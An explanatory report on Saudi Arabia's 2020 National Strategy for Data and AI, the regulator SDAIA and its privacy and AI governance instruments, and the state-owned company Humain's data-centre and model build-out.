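# Saudi Arabia's National Strategy for Data and AI and the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA)

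## What is SDAIA, and what did its 2020 strategy promise?

The Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA) is the state body that leads, promotes and regulates data and artificial intelligence (AI) in Saudi Arabia. King Salman created it by royal order on 30 August 2019. In October 2020, SDAIA launched the National Strategy for Data and AI (the 2020 strategy), which set targets for 2030. Both are part of Vision 2030, the 2016 national plan to make the economy less dependent on oil.

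### Why an oil state wanted an AI policy

Vision 2030 followed a collapse in the oil price. Crude peaked at $114 a barrel in mid-2014 and was trading at about $40 in early 2016. In 2015 oil brought the Saudi state 444.5 billion riyals (SAR), or $118.5 billion, according to MEED's *Saudi prince reveals economic vision* (2016). That was 23% less than the year before but still 73% of state revenue. The cabinet approved Vision 2030 on 25 April 2016. Mohammed bin Salman, then deputy crown prince, presented it in a television interview and said the country could live without oil by 2020.

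The plan is very broad, with 96 strategic objectives under three themes (society, economy and nation), according to Saudipedia's *Saudi Vision 2030*. The economic targets in MEED's *Vision 2030 the reforms announced so far* include raising non-oil government revenue from SAR 163 billion to SAR 1 trillion by 2030, and increasing the private sector's share of GDP from 40% to 65%. Saudi Arabia, then the world's 19th-largest economy, was to enter the top 15.

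Much of the money was to come through the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. The government planned to sell less than 5% of the state oil company, Aramco, and transfer Aramco's shares to the fund, which would then hold close to $3 trillion, according to PIF's *Vision 2030 reform plan announced*. The fund has grown a great deal but remains far below that figure. PIF (2026) reports that its assets rose from $150 billion in 2015 to more than $900 billion, and Saba and Ramadan's *Saudi PIF assets reach $910bln in 2025* compares the end-2025 figure with a target of $1.09 trillion. After ten years of Vision 2030, the IMF (2026) commended the growth of the non-oil economy, but oil and oil products still made up 69% of exports in its statistics.

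AI was part of this plan both as a new industry and as a way to run the state more cheaply. When the strategy was launched in 2020, Sharma, in *Saudi Arabia unveils national strategy for data and AI*, quoted a projection by the consultancy PwC that AI would contribute up to 12.4% of Saudi GDP by 2030. SDAIA was already using AI to look for ways to improve government processes, and Malin (2020), in *$20 billion investment target set for Saudi national AI strategy*, put the possible gain at about $10 billion in savings and extra revenue.

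SDAIA's *National Strategy for Data & AI* (2020) calls data "the oil of the 21st century", a resource that can bring a state better decisions, better services and new companies. According to SME10X's *Saudi National Strategy for Data and AI Approved*, SDAIA expected the strategy to contribute to 66 of the country's strategic goals. If those goals are among Vision 2030's 96 objectives, they make up about two thirds of them.

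### The authority and its three bodies

Royal Order A/471, which Amlak's *Royal Decrees* (2019) prints in English, has the authority report directly to the Prime Minister and makes the Deputy Prime Minister chairman of its board. In 2019 King Salman was Prime Minister and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman was his deputy. The Crown Prince has since become Prime Minister, and the newspaper Okaz still described him as chairman of SDAIA's board in 2026, so the authority now reports to its own chairman. He also chairs the PIF.

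A second order of the same date, number 74167, assigned the other eight seats by office. Four went to economic ministers: those of commerce and investment, of finance, of communications and information technology, and of economy and planning. The other four went to the interior minister, the national security adviser, and the heads of General Intelligence and State Security. Excluding the chairman, half of the first board therefore came from policing, intelligence and security. The ministers of health, education, energy and transport had no seat, although SDAIA named all four fields as priorities a year later.

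The authority's origins make the security half less surprising. Its oldest part, the National Information Center, began in 1979 as the Interior Ministry's Computer Center and took its present name in 1982. The royal order attached the center to SDAIA and left all its existing powers in place until the new authority had its own statutes. It also gave the center a part in drafting those arrangements within ninety days. On the same day, the King appointed Abdullah Alghamdi, who later became SDAIA's president, to direct the center. SDAIA therefore started with a working agency that had forty years of government records, along with two new bodies.

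The National Information Center holds the government's data and analyses it. Saudipedia's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA)* (2025) describes it as the only entity with the right to store government data. Ministries connect their systems to a common store, the data lake of the National Data Bank. The center catalogues the data there and offers government bodies services for using one another's data. A separate platform, Estishraf, uses the data to produce analyses and forecasts for senior officials. The center also runs the government cloud (Deem), the public-services portal Absher and the national login system Nafath.

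This centralisation went quickly. Malin reported that when the strategy came out, SDAIA was merging 83 data centres belonging to more than 40 government bodies and had brought over 80% of government datasets into the data bank. Saudipedia's *National Information Center* (2021) counted more than 240 government systems in the data lake. By 2026 the figure was above 430, according to Al Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia Emerges as AI Powerhouse under Vision 2030*.

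The National Data Management Office writes standards, policies and regulations on data and checks whether government bodies follow them. In September 2020, a month before the strategy appeared, SDAIA adopted five policies. One sorted government data into four levels of secrecy, and the others dealt with personal data, sharing between agencies, freedom of information and open data.

The third body, the National Center for AI, does research, builds applications and trains experts. SDAIA also made it responsible for advancing the AI part of the strategy. The communications minister, Abdullah Al-Sawaha, said the center was created to help improve performance through AI and the analysis of large datasets, according to Zawya's *AI center confirms Saudi Arabia’s drive toward innovative future*.

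One authority therefore stores the state's data, makes the rules for its use and promotes the industry that wants to use it. SDAIA's Arabic-language *National Framework of Professional Standards for Data and AI* calls the authority the national reference for all matters of organising, developing and handling data and AI. The 2020 strategy lists this arrangement among the kingdom's advantages, on the grounds that few such bodies report directly to their country's highest authority. A single owner is convenient for companies and ministries that need data, but it also puts the office that supervises data handling in the same organisation as the largest holder of data, which affects how SDAIA regulates.

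### The launch and the document

King Salman approved the strategy in August 2020, but SDAIA did not reveal its contents until the first Global AI Summit on 21 and 22 October. SDAIA organised the summit with the secretariat of the G20, the group of large economies, which Saudi Arabia chaired that year. The organisers had planned the summit for March but postponed it because of Covid-19 and held it online from Riyadh, with more than 200 participants and the motto "AI for the Good of Humanity". Alghamdi presented the strategy in a speech on the Crown Prince's behalf. In Arab News' *Saudi Arabia’s $20bn bid to lead the world in artificial intelligence* (2020), he regretted the "fierce competition between nations" over AI and said the summit would put collaboration first. The summit also produced a partnership with the World Bank to help developing countries, particularly in Africa, adopt AI.

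SDAIA calls the 32-page published document a "strategy narrative", and it is closer to a prospectus than to a plan with budgets and responsible offices. Its motto for the country is "Where the best of Data & AI is made reality". It divides the work into six dimensions with 15 streams of initiatives.

The first dimension, *ambition*, is about international standing, which SDAIA pursued mainly through the summit. *Skills* covers three groups: experts who work on innovation, specialists with a degree in the field, and the general workforce, who need only basic literacy in data and AI. For them SDAIA planned school and university courses, scholarships and a certification programme. Under *policies and regulations* it promised "the most welcoming legislation" for data and AI businesses, incentives for foreign companies and easier immigration for skilled staff.

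The document's most concrete commitment, also under policies, is SDAIA's promise to make government data open by default. Every dataset would be public unless publishing it would harm security, data protection or privacy. Between 2020 and 2025, government bodies were to record data in readable formats, and selected ministries were to publish the first datasets. From 2025, the rule was to extend to the whole government.

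For *investment*, SDAIA wanted a fund that would take on part of the risk for private investors, and an office to help them find projects. *Research and innovation* relied on the kingdom's new cities, such as NEOM on the Red Sea, to test technology and rules. The last dimension, *ecosystem*, included plans for individual sectors, shared platforms for small firms, smart cities, and chief data officers inside government.

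The strategy prioritised five sectors. In education, SDAIA hoped to bring teaching closer to what employers need, and in government to make the public sector more efficient. In healthcare, it aimed to widen access and improve prevention, and in energy to increase capacity and develop new related industries. Its goals for mobility were safer traffic and a regional hub for transport technology.

### From "national enabler" to "industry leader"

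SDAIA divided the strategy into three stages. In the first, "national enabler", AI would serve the urgent needs of Vision 2030 until 2025. By 2030 the country would become a "specialist", with the foundations of an advantage in a few niches. After 2030 it would become an "industry leader" that exports data and AI products, and SDAIA expected a new strategy for that stage.

This order of events is more cautious than the publicity around the launch. Global AI Summit's *Saudi Arabia Sets out Strategy to Become a World Leader*, the official press release, promised that the kingdom would be one of the leading AI economies by 2030, while the strategy document puts that after 2030. Anyone who judges the 2020 strategy by whether Saudi Arabia is a global leader by the end of the decade is using the press release's target.

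The strategy's timetable ends in 2025, five years before its targets fall due. SDAIA planned to formulate the strategy in 2020, test initiatives in 2021, add more in 2022 and 2023, and speed them up nationally in 2024 and 2025. No successor has replaced the strategy. The OECD's policy list, *AI initiatives from Saudi Arabia*, still shows the 2020 document as the national strategy. *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026), by DGA Group, an advisory firm with clients in the kingdom, says the strategy continues to guide SDAIA's work.

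### The targets for 2030

SDAIA published nine targets in a single list. The list follows the order of the strategy's dimensions but starts with skills, so the ambition dimension has no target. SDAIA gave no 2020 starting figure for any of the targets.

| Dimension | Target for 2030 | Left undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | About 40% of the workforce with training in basic data and AI literacy | What counts as basic literacy |
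| Skills | About 15,000 local specialists in the workforce | Which jobs or degrees qualify |
| Skills | About 5,000 experts | Whether foreigners count |
| Policies and regulations | Top 10 countries in open data | Which index |
| Policies and regulations | "High maturity" of legislation | Which scale, and who judges |
| Investment | About SAR 30 billion in foreign direct investment | What counts as data and AI |
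| Investment | About SAR 45 billion in local investment | What counts as data and AI |
| Research and innovation | Top 20 countries in peer-reviewed publications | Number of papers, or citations |
| Ecosystem | About 300 startups | What counts as a data and AI startup |

The headline figures of the launch are sums of these targets. The 20,000 people in Alghamdi's speech are the 15,000 specialists plus the 5,000 experts. The two investment targets total SAR 75 billion, or $20 billion at the riyal's fixed rate of 3.75 to the dollar, of which $8 billion would come from abroad and $12 billion from inside the country.

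The figures in the speech are right, but it describes the targets differently from the document. Alyusuf (2020), in *MBS calls on all dreamers to join KSA to shape the future*, reported that Alghamdi said Saudi Arabia would "train" 20,000 specialists and experts. The document counts specialists "in workforce", which is a harder target because a person can finish a course and then work in another field or leave the country. Training figures alone therefore don't show whether the kingdom has met the original target. Alghamdi also spoke of "attracting" $20 billion. According to the document, the domestic part includes government money, so the state can meet some of the target by spending more itself.

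The sum was not large by Saudi standards either, at $2 billion a year over ten years. The PIF alone put more than $199 billion into new projects in the kingdom between 2021 and 2025, or about $40 billion a year.

The strategy's best-known goal, a place among the top 15 countries in AI, is not in the document. Alghamdi announced it in the launch speech, and SDAIA repeated it to the press the same day, as Argaam's *Saudi Arabia rolls out national strategy for data, artificial intelligence* (2020) shows. Malin's report placed it under ambition, the one dimension for which the document has no target. Later summaries, including Saudipedia's and DGA Group's, list it with the strategy's other aims as if it were in the document. It is a real government commitment, since Alghamdi was speaking as the head of SDAIA. But Alghamdi did not say which ranking the goal referred to, and international AI rankings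 measure different things, from research papers to government readiness.

The open-data and publication targets are vague in the same way. The target of "high maturity" for legislation is vaguer still, because without a scale a government can declare it met in almost any year. SDAIA may have settled these points internally. The document mentions "a wide range of KPIs" (key performance indicators) for tracking progress but does not list them. The investment and startup targets are firmer because they name a quantity, though a broad definition of an AI company would make both much easier to reach.

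None of the nine targets concerns computing capacity. The document mentions the growth of computing power as one cause of AI's progress, calls for "a robust digital infrastructure" and praises the government cloud, but it sets no goal for chips, data centres or the electricity to run them. It also sets no goal for building AI models, although it counts the world's 420 million Arabic speakers among the kingdom's advantages. In 2020, SDAIA thought the shortages were of trained people, usable data, investors and suitable laws. Computing capacity became central to Saudi AI policy only in May 2025, when the kingdom launched Humain, a company majority-owned by the PIF.

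## How does SDAIA regulate data and AI?

Saudi Arabia has a binding privacy law, which SDAIA enforces, but no law specific to AI. SDAIA covers AI mostly through non-binding principles, guidelines and frameworks. In 2026 it proposed stricter rules, including compulsory registration of AI companies, but these were still in draft as of early September.

### One binding law and a dozen guidelines

The Personal Data Protection Law (PDPL) came into force in September 2023, and organisations had a year to comply before full enforcement began on 14 September 2024. It governs how they collect, use and transfer personal data, and it gives people rights over the data held about them. It places duties on both the organisation that decides how to use the data and any contractor that processes it. SDAIA issued the detailed regulations, including those on sending data abroad. The law matters for AI because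 companies train and run many models on personal data.

CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, a law firm's guide, reports that the kingdom has no AI-specific law and has not announced a formal process to pass one. SDAIA's AI guidance is binding only where an enforceable law, such as the Personal Data Protection Law (PDPL), backs it. SDAIA can therefore act under the PDPL if a company's chatbot leaks customer records. But if the chatbot gives biased or false answers without misusing personal data, the company has departed from SDAIA's principles, which carry no penalty of their own.

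Other regulators cover some of what SDAIA does not. The National Cybersecurity Authority enforces security controls that apply to AI systems in the organisations it regulates, and the Communications, Space and Technology Commission licenses cloud services and data centres. The central bank and the food and drug authority apply their own rules to AI in finance and healthcare.

The oldest piece of SDAIA's guidance is the AI Ethics Principles. A SDAIA spokesman dated them to 2022, but the first edition of SDAIA's Arabic text carries the date September 2023. Lexology's *Artificial Intelligence Law* explains the gap: SDAIA consulted on a draft before issuing the final version. There are seven principles:

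- integrity and fairness
- privacy and security
- humanity, which includes keeping people in control of choices
- social and environmental benefit
- reliability and safety
- transparency and explainability
- accountability and responsibility

The law firm Morrison Foerster notes that the document describes SDAIA as the regulatory, supervisory and enforcement authority, and that organisations adopting the principles must nominate people to ethics roles. However, adoption is voluntary.

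SDAIA had launched ten documents on AI governance by June 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *SDAIA Builds Regulatory Environment for Data, AI to Promote Responsible Use*. In September, one of its advisers spoke of more than 12 tools, according to Al Eqtisadiah's *السعودية تطور أكثر من 12 أداة للحوكمة وتنظيم الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). For example, the guideline on generative AI for government bodies prohibits staff from entering restricted data and requires a person to review every output. The deepfake guidelines recommend watermarks and the consent of the person shown. In November, Saudi Arabia set out principles for the media that call for disclosure of synthetic content, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia sets out AI principles for media* (2026).

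In April 2025, the government published a draft Global AI Hub Law for consultation. It would create "data embassies", facilities in Saudi Arabia where foreign entities could keep data under their own country's law. A foreign bank, for example, could rent space in a Riyadh data centre without placing its records under Saudi law. Despite its title, the draft would not regulate AI systems. It would help Saudi Arabia sell computing capacity abroad, and it fits the 2020 strategy's promise of welcoming legislation. CMS reports that the government has not enacted the law.

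### The drafts of the Year of AI

On 10 March 2026 the government declared 2026 the Year of Artificial Intelligence, and new rules and consultations followed within weeks. The table draws on a status list DGA Group published in July and on later entries in an OECD database.

| Instrument | Main content | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data Monetization Policy | Government bodies may sell data products, but not raw data | Issued 19 June |
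| National AI Risk Management Framework | A method for finding, scoring and treating AI risks | Launched 14 July, not binding |
| Responsible AI Policy | Risk tiers, registration, labels and audits | Draft, still under development on 8 September |
| AI-First Policy | AI as the default consideration in public services | Draft, consultation until 28 July |
| AI Cybersecurity Guidelines (National Cybersecurity Authority) | Security controls for building and running AI | Draft, consultation until 5 August, not binding |
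| Three guides under the PDPL | Privacy certificates, and licences for certifiers and auditors | Drafts, consultation until 6 August |

The Responsible AI Policy, on which SDAIA consulted from 3 April to 3 May, would change the most for companies. It covers government bodies, companies, non-profits and individuals who develop, use or publish AI applications in the kingdom. It sorts AI systems into four risk tiers (critical, high, limited and low), and high-risk systems would face audits, according to Access Partnership's *Saudi Arabia moves to operationalise responsible AI governance* (2026). SDAIA would also award ethics labels based on how far an organisation complies, and run a sandbox, a controlled setting where companies can test and certify systems.

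Companies that develop, operate or deploy AI services would have to register with SDAIA and renew their certificate every year. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, the requirement would apply first to large companies and those in high-risk sectors, so most startups would have more time to comply.

The internal duties are heavier. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority opened consultation*, an organisation would need an AI office that reports to SDAIA, an evaluator who reviews its systems, and at least one "protection representative" who monitors them. It would have to document each system's life cycle, record incidents and protect children from harm. Developers would also have to put tamper-resistant watermarks in all AI outputs, according to Digital Policy Alert. This is feasible for images and video but much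 harder for short text, which a user can rewrite.

The policy is detailed, but it is unclear whether it will bind anyone. The OECD's database entry, *Responsible AI Policy* (2026), classifies it as binding but lists it as "proposed or under development". According to the entry, later regulations, standards and compliance mechanisms are expected to make the policy more enforceable. The entry also reports "early outcomes", such as greater awareness of AI governance, even though the policy was not yet in force.

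The AI-First Policy, by contrast, would have government bodies consider AI by default when they design services or run their operations, subject to human oversight and data protection. SDAIA is therefore writing both the policy to increase ministries' use of AI and the policy to ensure they use it carefully. The two are compatible in principle, but the practical effect depends largely on which one SDAIA measures ministries by, since new AI systems are easier to count than harms avoided.

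The Data Monetization Policy, which is already in place, treats government data as a national asset and lets government bodies earn money from products and services built on it. Companies may use these products only under licence and for approved purposes. The policy also covers data that private firms gather while working for the government, according to GCC Business News' *SDAIA issues data monetization policy to boost Saudi data economy*. The PDPL takes precedence over the policy, and the existing rules on freedom of information continue to apply.

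Letting ministries charge for data analysis is in tension with the 2020 strategy, in which SDAIA promised to make government data open by default. A ministry that can charge for traffic analysis has a reason not to publish the underlying traffic data for free. SDAIA could limit the problem by requiring ministries to publish the basic datasets and charge only for the work they add.

### How the risk framework works

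The National AI Risk Management Framework is the most developed of the 2026 documents. It applies to government and private organisations in every sector, but it is not binding and sets no performance standards or tests for models.

Sources give different dates for the framework. SDAIA launched it on 14 July 2026, as Arab News' *Kingdom launches framework for responsible AI adoption* (2026) reported that day from the state news agency. Digital Policy Alert gives the same date for its adoption. The law firm Gowling WLG dates publication to April, perhaps from the document itself. The September date comes from *Saudi Arabia strengthens AI governance with unified risk framework* (Elshaeri, 2026), an article about the framework SDAIA had already launched. The US International Trade Administration encouraged American companies to comment on an earlier draft.

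Gowling WLG describes SDAIA's national framework for managing AI risks as a cycle of five phases. SDAIA's launch announcement, printed in Al Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Introduces National Framework for Managing AI Risks*, lists four because it combines identifying and assessing risks into one step. The framework's appendix applies the method to a government agency whose staff use a large language model to draft memos, meeting summaries and internal reports.

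1. **Context and scope.** The agency writes down what the system is for, what uses it forbids, which data go in and out, and where a person must check the work. In the example, staff review every output, the model runs on internal or approved government infrastructure, and only non-sensitive data may enter it.
2. **Identification.** The agency lists what could go wrong under seven headings: bias and discrimination, privacy and security, misinformation, harmful use, human-machine interaction, social and environmental effects, and the system's own safety and limitations. An invented figure in a memo would count as misinformation, and a reviewer who stops checking would fall under human-machine interaction.
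3. **Assessment.** It scores each risk for likelihood and impact and multiplies the two.
4. **Treatment.** It chooses to avoid the risk, reduce it, transfer part of it by contract or insurance, or accept it. Each safeguard gets an owner and a deadline. The agency then scores the remaining risk and decides whether to approve, restrict or stop the system.
5. **Monitoring.** It tracks errors and changes in performance, investigates incidents, and reviews the risks when the model, the data or the rules change.

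Even in this modest case the appendix finds eight risks, all of which come out as medium.

In the full scoring table, the rows give the probability that the harm occurs within a year, and the columns give its impact.

| Likelihood | Low impact (1) | Medium (2) | High (3) | Catastrophic (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, under 1% (1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Unlikely, 1–10% (2) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Likely, 10–50% (3) | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
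| Near-certain, 50% or more (4) | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |

A score of 1 or 2 is low, 3 to 6 is medium, 8 to 12 is high, and 16 is catastrophic. Gowling WLG says "catastrophic" impact is reserved for the worst harms, such as a danger to the public, the loss of fundamental rights or a huge leak of sensitive information.

The scale gives managers, engineers and regulators a common vocabulary, and it makes an organisation write down risks it might otherwise never discuss. It also sensibly rates any catastrophic harm as at least medium, however unlikely.

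The scoring is a crude measure of danger. A catastrophe with a yearly probability under 1% scores 4, the same as a trivial harm that is almost certain. If one system has a 0.5% chance each year of leaking a million medical records and another is sure to misspell ten names, the expected loss is 5,000 records in the first case and ten misspelt names in the second, yet both risks are rated "medium". A catastrophe with a 40% yearly probability scores 12, which is still below the top band. Only one of the sixteen cells is in that band, and it requires a catastrophe with a yearly probability of at least 50%. Few organisations would knowingly run a system with that risk, so the top band has little practical use.

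The scores also don't measure the combined risk across organisations. If 100 agencies each run a system with a 0.9% yearly chance of catastrophe, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is about 60%. Each agency's register would still show a medium risk. SDAIA, which has a view across the whole government, would have to calculate the combined risk itself.

The formula also has no term for uncertainty, even though the framework defines AI risk by likelihood, severity and uncertainty about how a model will behave. For a new system, there may not be enough data to tell a 0.5% risk from a 2% risk, and for a catastrophic harm that difference raises the score from 4 to 8. An organisation can work around this by sending every catastrophic risk to senior management, whatever its score, and recording how confident it is in each estimate.

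The framework may become more important if binding rules follow non-binding documents of this kind, as DGA Group expects. SDAIA has already presented the method to more than 150 specialists from 45 public and private bodies, according to Al Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Showcases National AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). If the Responsible AI Policy makes risk assessment compulsory, SDAIA will have to explain how the policy and the framework fit together, because the framework scores individual risks while the policy puts whole systems into tiers with different names.

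### Promoter, data holder and privacy supervisor

SDAIA enforces the privacy law, so it has to judge whether its own handling of the state's data and the AI projects it wants to succeed comply with that law. EU law requires privacy regulators to act with complete independence, whereas SDAIA reports to the Prime Minister, who is also its chairman.

SDAIA's conflict of interest is small when it regulates ordinary private companies. It has no obvious reason to protect a retailer that leaks its customers' addresses, for example. The conflict is larger when the state itself uses the data. SDAIA wrote the policy under which ministries sell data products, and it would also decide whether a sale broke the PDPL. Humain, the state-owned AI company, is another difficult case because the Crown Prince chairs both SDAIA and the PIF, Humain's majority owner.

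Surveillance is the more serious concern. A central store fed by hundreds of government systems makes it easier to combine the information different agencies hold about one person, and the security services were well represented on SDAIA's first board. In 2019, before SDAIA existed, rights groups including Human Rights Watch criticised Absher, now SDAIA's public-services portal, because men could use it to grant or refuse permission for women under their guardianship to travel abroad. Saudi law imposed the restriction, and the government lifted it for women aged 21 and over later that year. But the portal had made the restriction quicker to apply, and a privacy regulator inside the organisation that now runs the portal is badly placed to object to such a use.

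The enforcement record could help resolve some of these doubts, but little of it is public. The news site AI in Arabia counts 48 decisions on violations of the PDPL in 2024 and 2025, or about two a month. If that figure is right, there is at least some enforcement of the law. But to judge SDAIA's independence, one would need to know how many of those decisions went against ministries, security agencies or SDAIA itself.

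SDAIA defends centralisation on the grounds of consistency. According to the OECD entry on the Responsible AI Policy, government bodies differ widely in their experience with AI and use inconsistent definitions and methods, and the policy should reduce these differences. A single authority can also assign its few experts where they are most useful and give companies one main office to deal with. SDAIA's president, Abdullah Alghamdi, said in September 2026 that the purpose of governance was not to slow innovation but to keep pace with it and preserve the human role.

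These are good reasons for one body to write AI policy, but weaker reasons for it to supervise privacy too, since a separate office could do that using SDAIA's definitions and standards. The draft guides under the PDPL would bring in private certifiers and auditors, who should help catch careless companies. They would do little to make supervision more independent, because SDAIA would set the standards for licensing them.

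### SDAIA's role abroad

SDAIA also represents the kingdom in international AI work, most visibly at UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. Saudi Arabia was among the first countries to adopt UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, and UNESCO published an assessment of the country's readiness in December 2024, according to Okaz. The recommendation is not binding, but it says AI should not be used for mass surveillance, so critics at home and abroad can cite a standard the government has accepted.

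Riyadh hosts the UNESCO-sponsored International Center for AI Research and Ethics. The Saudi cabinet approved the center's statute in August 2026 (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Saudi Cabinet Establishes Legal Framework for the International Center for AI Research*, 2026). The city also hosted UNESCO's global forum on AI ethics from 14 to 17 September, where Alghamdi called on governments to turn shared principles into action (Hassan, *‘Turn shared principles into action,’ Saudi AI chief tells UNESCO forum*, 2026).

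SDAIA has also worked with bodies in which Western governments have more influence. Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia contributes to preparing first international report on AI safety* (2025) reports that SDAIA contributed recommendations on digital governance to that report, a project of 30 countries and several international organisations. Saudi Arabia is not a member of the OECD, but it has joined the OECD's recommendation on AI and launched an Arabic-language observatory of AI risks in the Middle East with the organisation.

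In February 2026, Alghamdi announced at a summit in New Delhi that Saudi Arabia had joined the Global Partnership on AI, an OECD-hosted group of more than 40 members. It was the first Arab member, according to InDiplomacy. SDAIA holds the Saudi seat. Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia becomes member of OECD-hosted GPAI* lists attracting foreign investment and gaining a say in international standards among the aims of joining.

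## What is Humain, and how large is its computing build-out?

Humain is a state-owned company that builds data centres, rents out computing power, develops AI models and sells applications. The PIF launched it in May 2025, the month US President Donald Trump visited the kingdom, and American chipmakers immediately joined as partners. Humain plans to have 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2030, more than six times what the whole country had in early 2026. Its first large systems went live in August 2026, but the announcement did not give their size.

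### Why the PIF founded a company

By 2025, AI developers were short of chips and the electricity to run them, and Saudi Arabia had energy, land and capital. *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026) describes Humain as the main company through which the PIF pursues its AI ambitions. It cites the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, which expects demand from Saudi public bodies that must keep their data in the country, large cloud companies that prefer to lease rather than build data centres in a new market, and AI users looking for cheap and plentiful power.

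Humain also wants to become one of the world's leading exporters of AI, according to a joint release by the PIF and Aramco reprinted in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026). SDAIA's strategy had left exports for the stage after 2030, so Humain is trying to export earlier than planned, with computing capacity as its main product.

Humain has four lines of business. It develops data centres (the buildings, power and cooling). It fills them with GPUs and rents these out as a cloud service, so customers can train or run models without buying chips. It develops models, mainly the Arabic-language ALLaM. It also sells applications, which Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) lists as the chatbot Humain Chat, the Horizon computers and Humain One.

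Humain One is software for companies that want to use AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. Humain (2026) describes a workspace for building the agents, a tool for testing them, another for finding security problems, and a system that supplies them with data. Customers anywhere can buy it through the online marketplace of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business.

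Unlike SDAIA, Humain has to find paying customers. The two overlap in computing because SDAIA is keeping its own infrastructure for government. Its Hexagon data centre in Riyadh has a planned capacity of 480 megawatts, slightly more than the combined capacity of all Saudi data centres in early 2026. Hexagon belongs to SDAIA, so it should not count towards Humain's goal.

### How ALLaM moved from SDAIA to Humain

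SDAIA developed the first versions of the ALLaM model in a public research centre, and IBM began offering it to its business customers in May 2024. Humain launched a year later and then took over ALLaM. In August 2025 the company released Humain Chat, which ran on a version of ALLaM with 34 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training).

There is little evidence on how good ALLaM is by the standards of late 2026. The PIF and Aramco call it one of the world's most powerful Arabic models, but their release contains no test scores. Their claim also compares ALLaM only with other Arabic models, while a Saudi ministry choosing a chatbot would also compare it with the leading American and Chinese models, which can answer questions in Arabic. A useful test would give all of them the same Arabic questions, including some in dialect and some on Saudi law.

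Humain's deals suggest that it does not rely on ALLaM alone. In August 2026 it agreed with the French developer Mistral to work on frontier models that perform strongly in Arabic, a collaboration that Mistral (2026) values at hundreds of millions of euros. Humain also works with Nvidia's open Nemotron models, and its agreement with Elon Musk's xAI includes bringing the Grok models to Saudi Arabia. These deals don't prove that ALLaM is weak, since a cloud company would want to offer several models anyway, but Humain would have less reason to pay for new Arabic models if ALLaM already matched the best.

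### Who owns Humain, and who pays

The PIF owned all of Humain until 1 November 2026, when Aramco completed its purchase of 49% (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Aramco Acquires 49% Stake in HUMAIN* (2026) gives the date). The PIF kept 51%. Aramco is putting about $2.6 billion in cash into Humain during 2026 to fund the company's expansion, along with AI, computing and digital assets. The release gives no value for those assets, so dividing $2.6 billion by 49% would not show what Humain is worth.

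Aramco is also a likely customer, since it plans to use Humain's infrastructure for AI in its oil and gas operations. The deal lets the PIF share the cost of Humain with Aramco. Kurt Davis Jr of Alvarez & Marsal told Hancock that the fund had been explicit that its companies "must reduce their draw on the sovereign". The saving is smaller for the Saudi state as a whole, because Aramco's cash is oil money that could otherwise have gone to the treasury as dividends.

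On 8 November the state's National Infrastructure Fund, chaired by the economy minister, signed two loans to Humain worth up to $667 million in total. They are the first under the fund's programme for AI data centres, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) reports that up to $293.3 million is for GPUs and up to $373.3 million is for substations, transmission lines and grid connections.

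Humain hopes to raise private money in several ways:

- **A share listing.** In October 2025 its chief executive, Tareq Amin, said he aimed to list Humain in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029. Preparations had begun by September 2026, but the company had set no definite timetable or size.
- **A data-centre fund.** Humain wants Saudi and foreign investors to put $2.5 billion into new sites.
- **Partners that build.** AirTrunk, a data-centre company owned by the investment firm Blackstone and a Canadian pension fund, agreed in October 2025 to develop sites with Humain, with an initial investment of about $3 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Blackstone, Riyadh’s Humain Ink $3 Billion Data Center Deal* (2025).

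Humain also plans a venture fund of $10 billion or more, which Amin said could launch by the end of 2026. It would buy stakes in AI companies, using capital that Humain could otherwise spend on data centres. The fund is linked to the build-out because Humain will invest only in companies that commit to using Saudi data centres for part of their computing or to employing people in the kingdom. Mohammed Soliman of the advisory firm McLarty Associates called this "industrial policy in a venture wrapper".

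### What is running, and what is only planned

Saudi data-centre capacity rose from 68 megawatts in 2021 to 467 megawatts in the first quarter of 2026, according to official figures cited by Hancock. These figures cover the whole country, so they don't measure Humain's AI computing capacity.

Humain reached its first big milestone on 31 August 2026, when AMD (2026) announced that systems with its GPUs and Cisco networking were live in Saudi Arabia and serving Humain's customers. Le Maistre (2026), in *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle*, fairly credited the company with moving quickly from a PowerPoint plan to a service launch. A year earlier, Amin had promised sites in Riyadh and Dammam for the second quarter of 2026 with up to 100 megawatts each, according to Bloomberg Law's *Saudi’s Humain to Open Data Centers With US Chips in 2026* (2025). AMD (2025) had announced a first phase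 of 100 megawatts. AMD did not say in its 2026 release how much capacity went live, so it is unclear whether Humain has fully met either plan.

The clearest case of new construction is at Oxagon, NEOM's industrial city. Humain and the Saudi developer DataVolt are building 100 megawatts of data center capacity there, which they expect to be available in 2028, according to NEOM's *HUMAIN partners with DataVolt to jointly develop 100MW* (2026). The 100 megawatts are part of the 360-megawatt first phase of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus, but the announcement gives no delivery date for the full phase or the campus.

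Financing is another separate step. The GPU loan of November 2026 covers about 25 megawatts. The grid loan pays for connections that could eventually serve up to 1 gigawatt, but they provide no computing capacity until someone builds data centres there and installs chips.

The announced plans are much larger than any of this.

| Project | Announced plan | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Up to 500 MW over five years | 14 MW due to begin by the end of 2026; 70 MW in 2027, subject to final agreements |
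| AMD and Cisco | Up to 1 GW by 2030 | First systems live, size not given; up to 250 MW more from 2027 |
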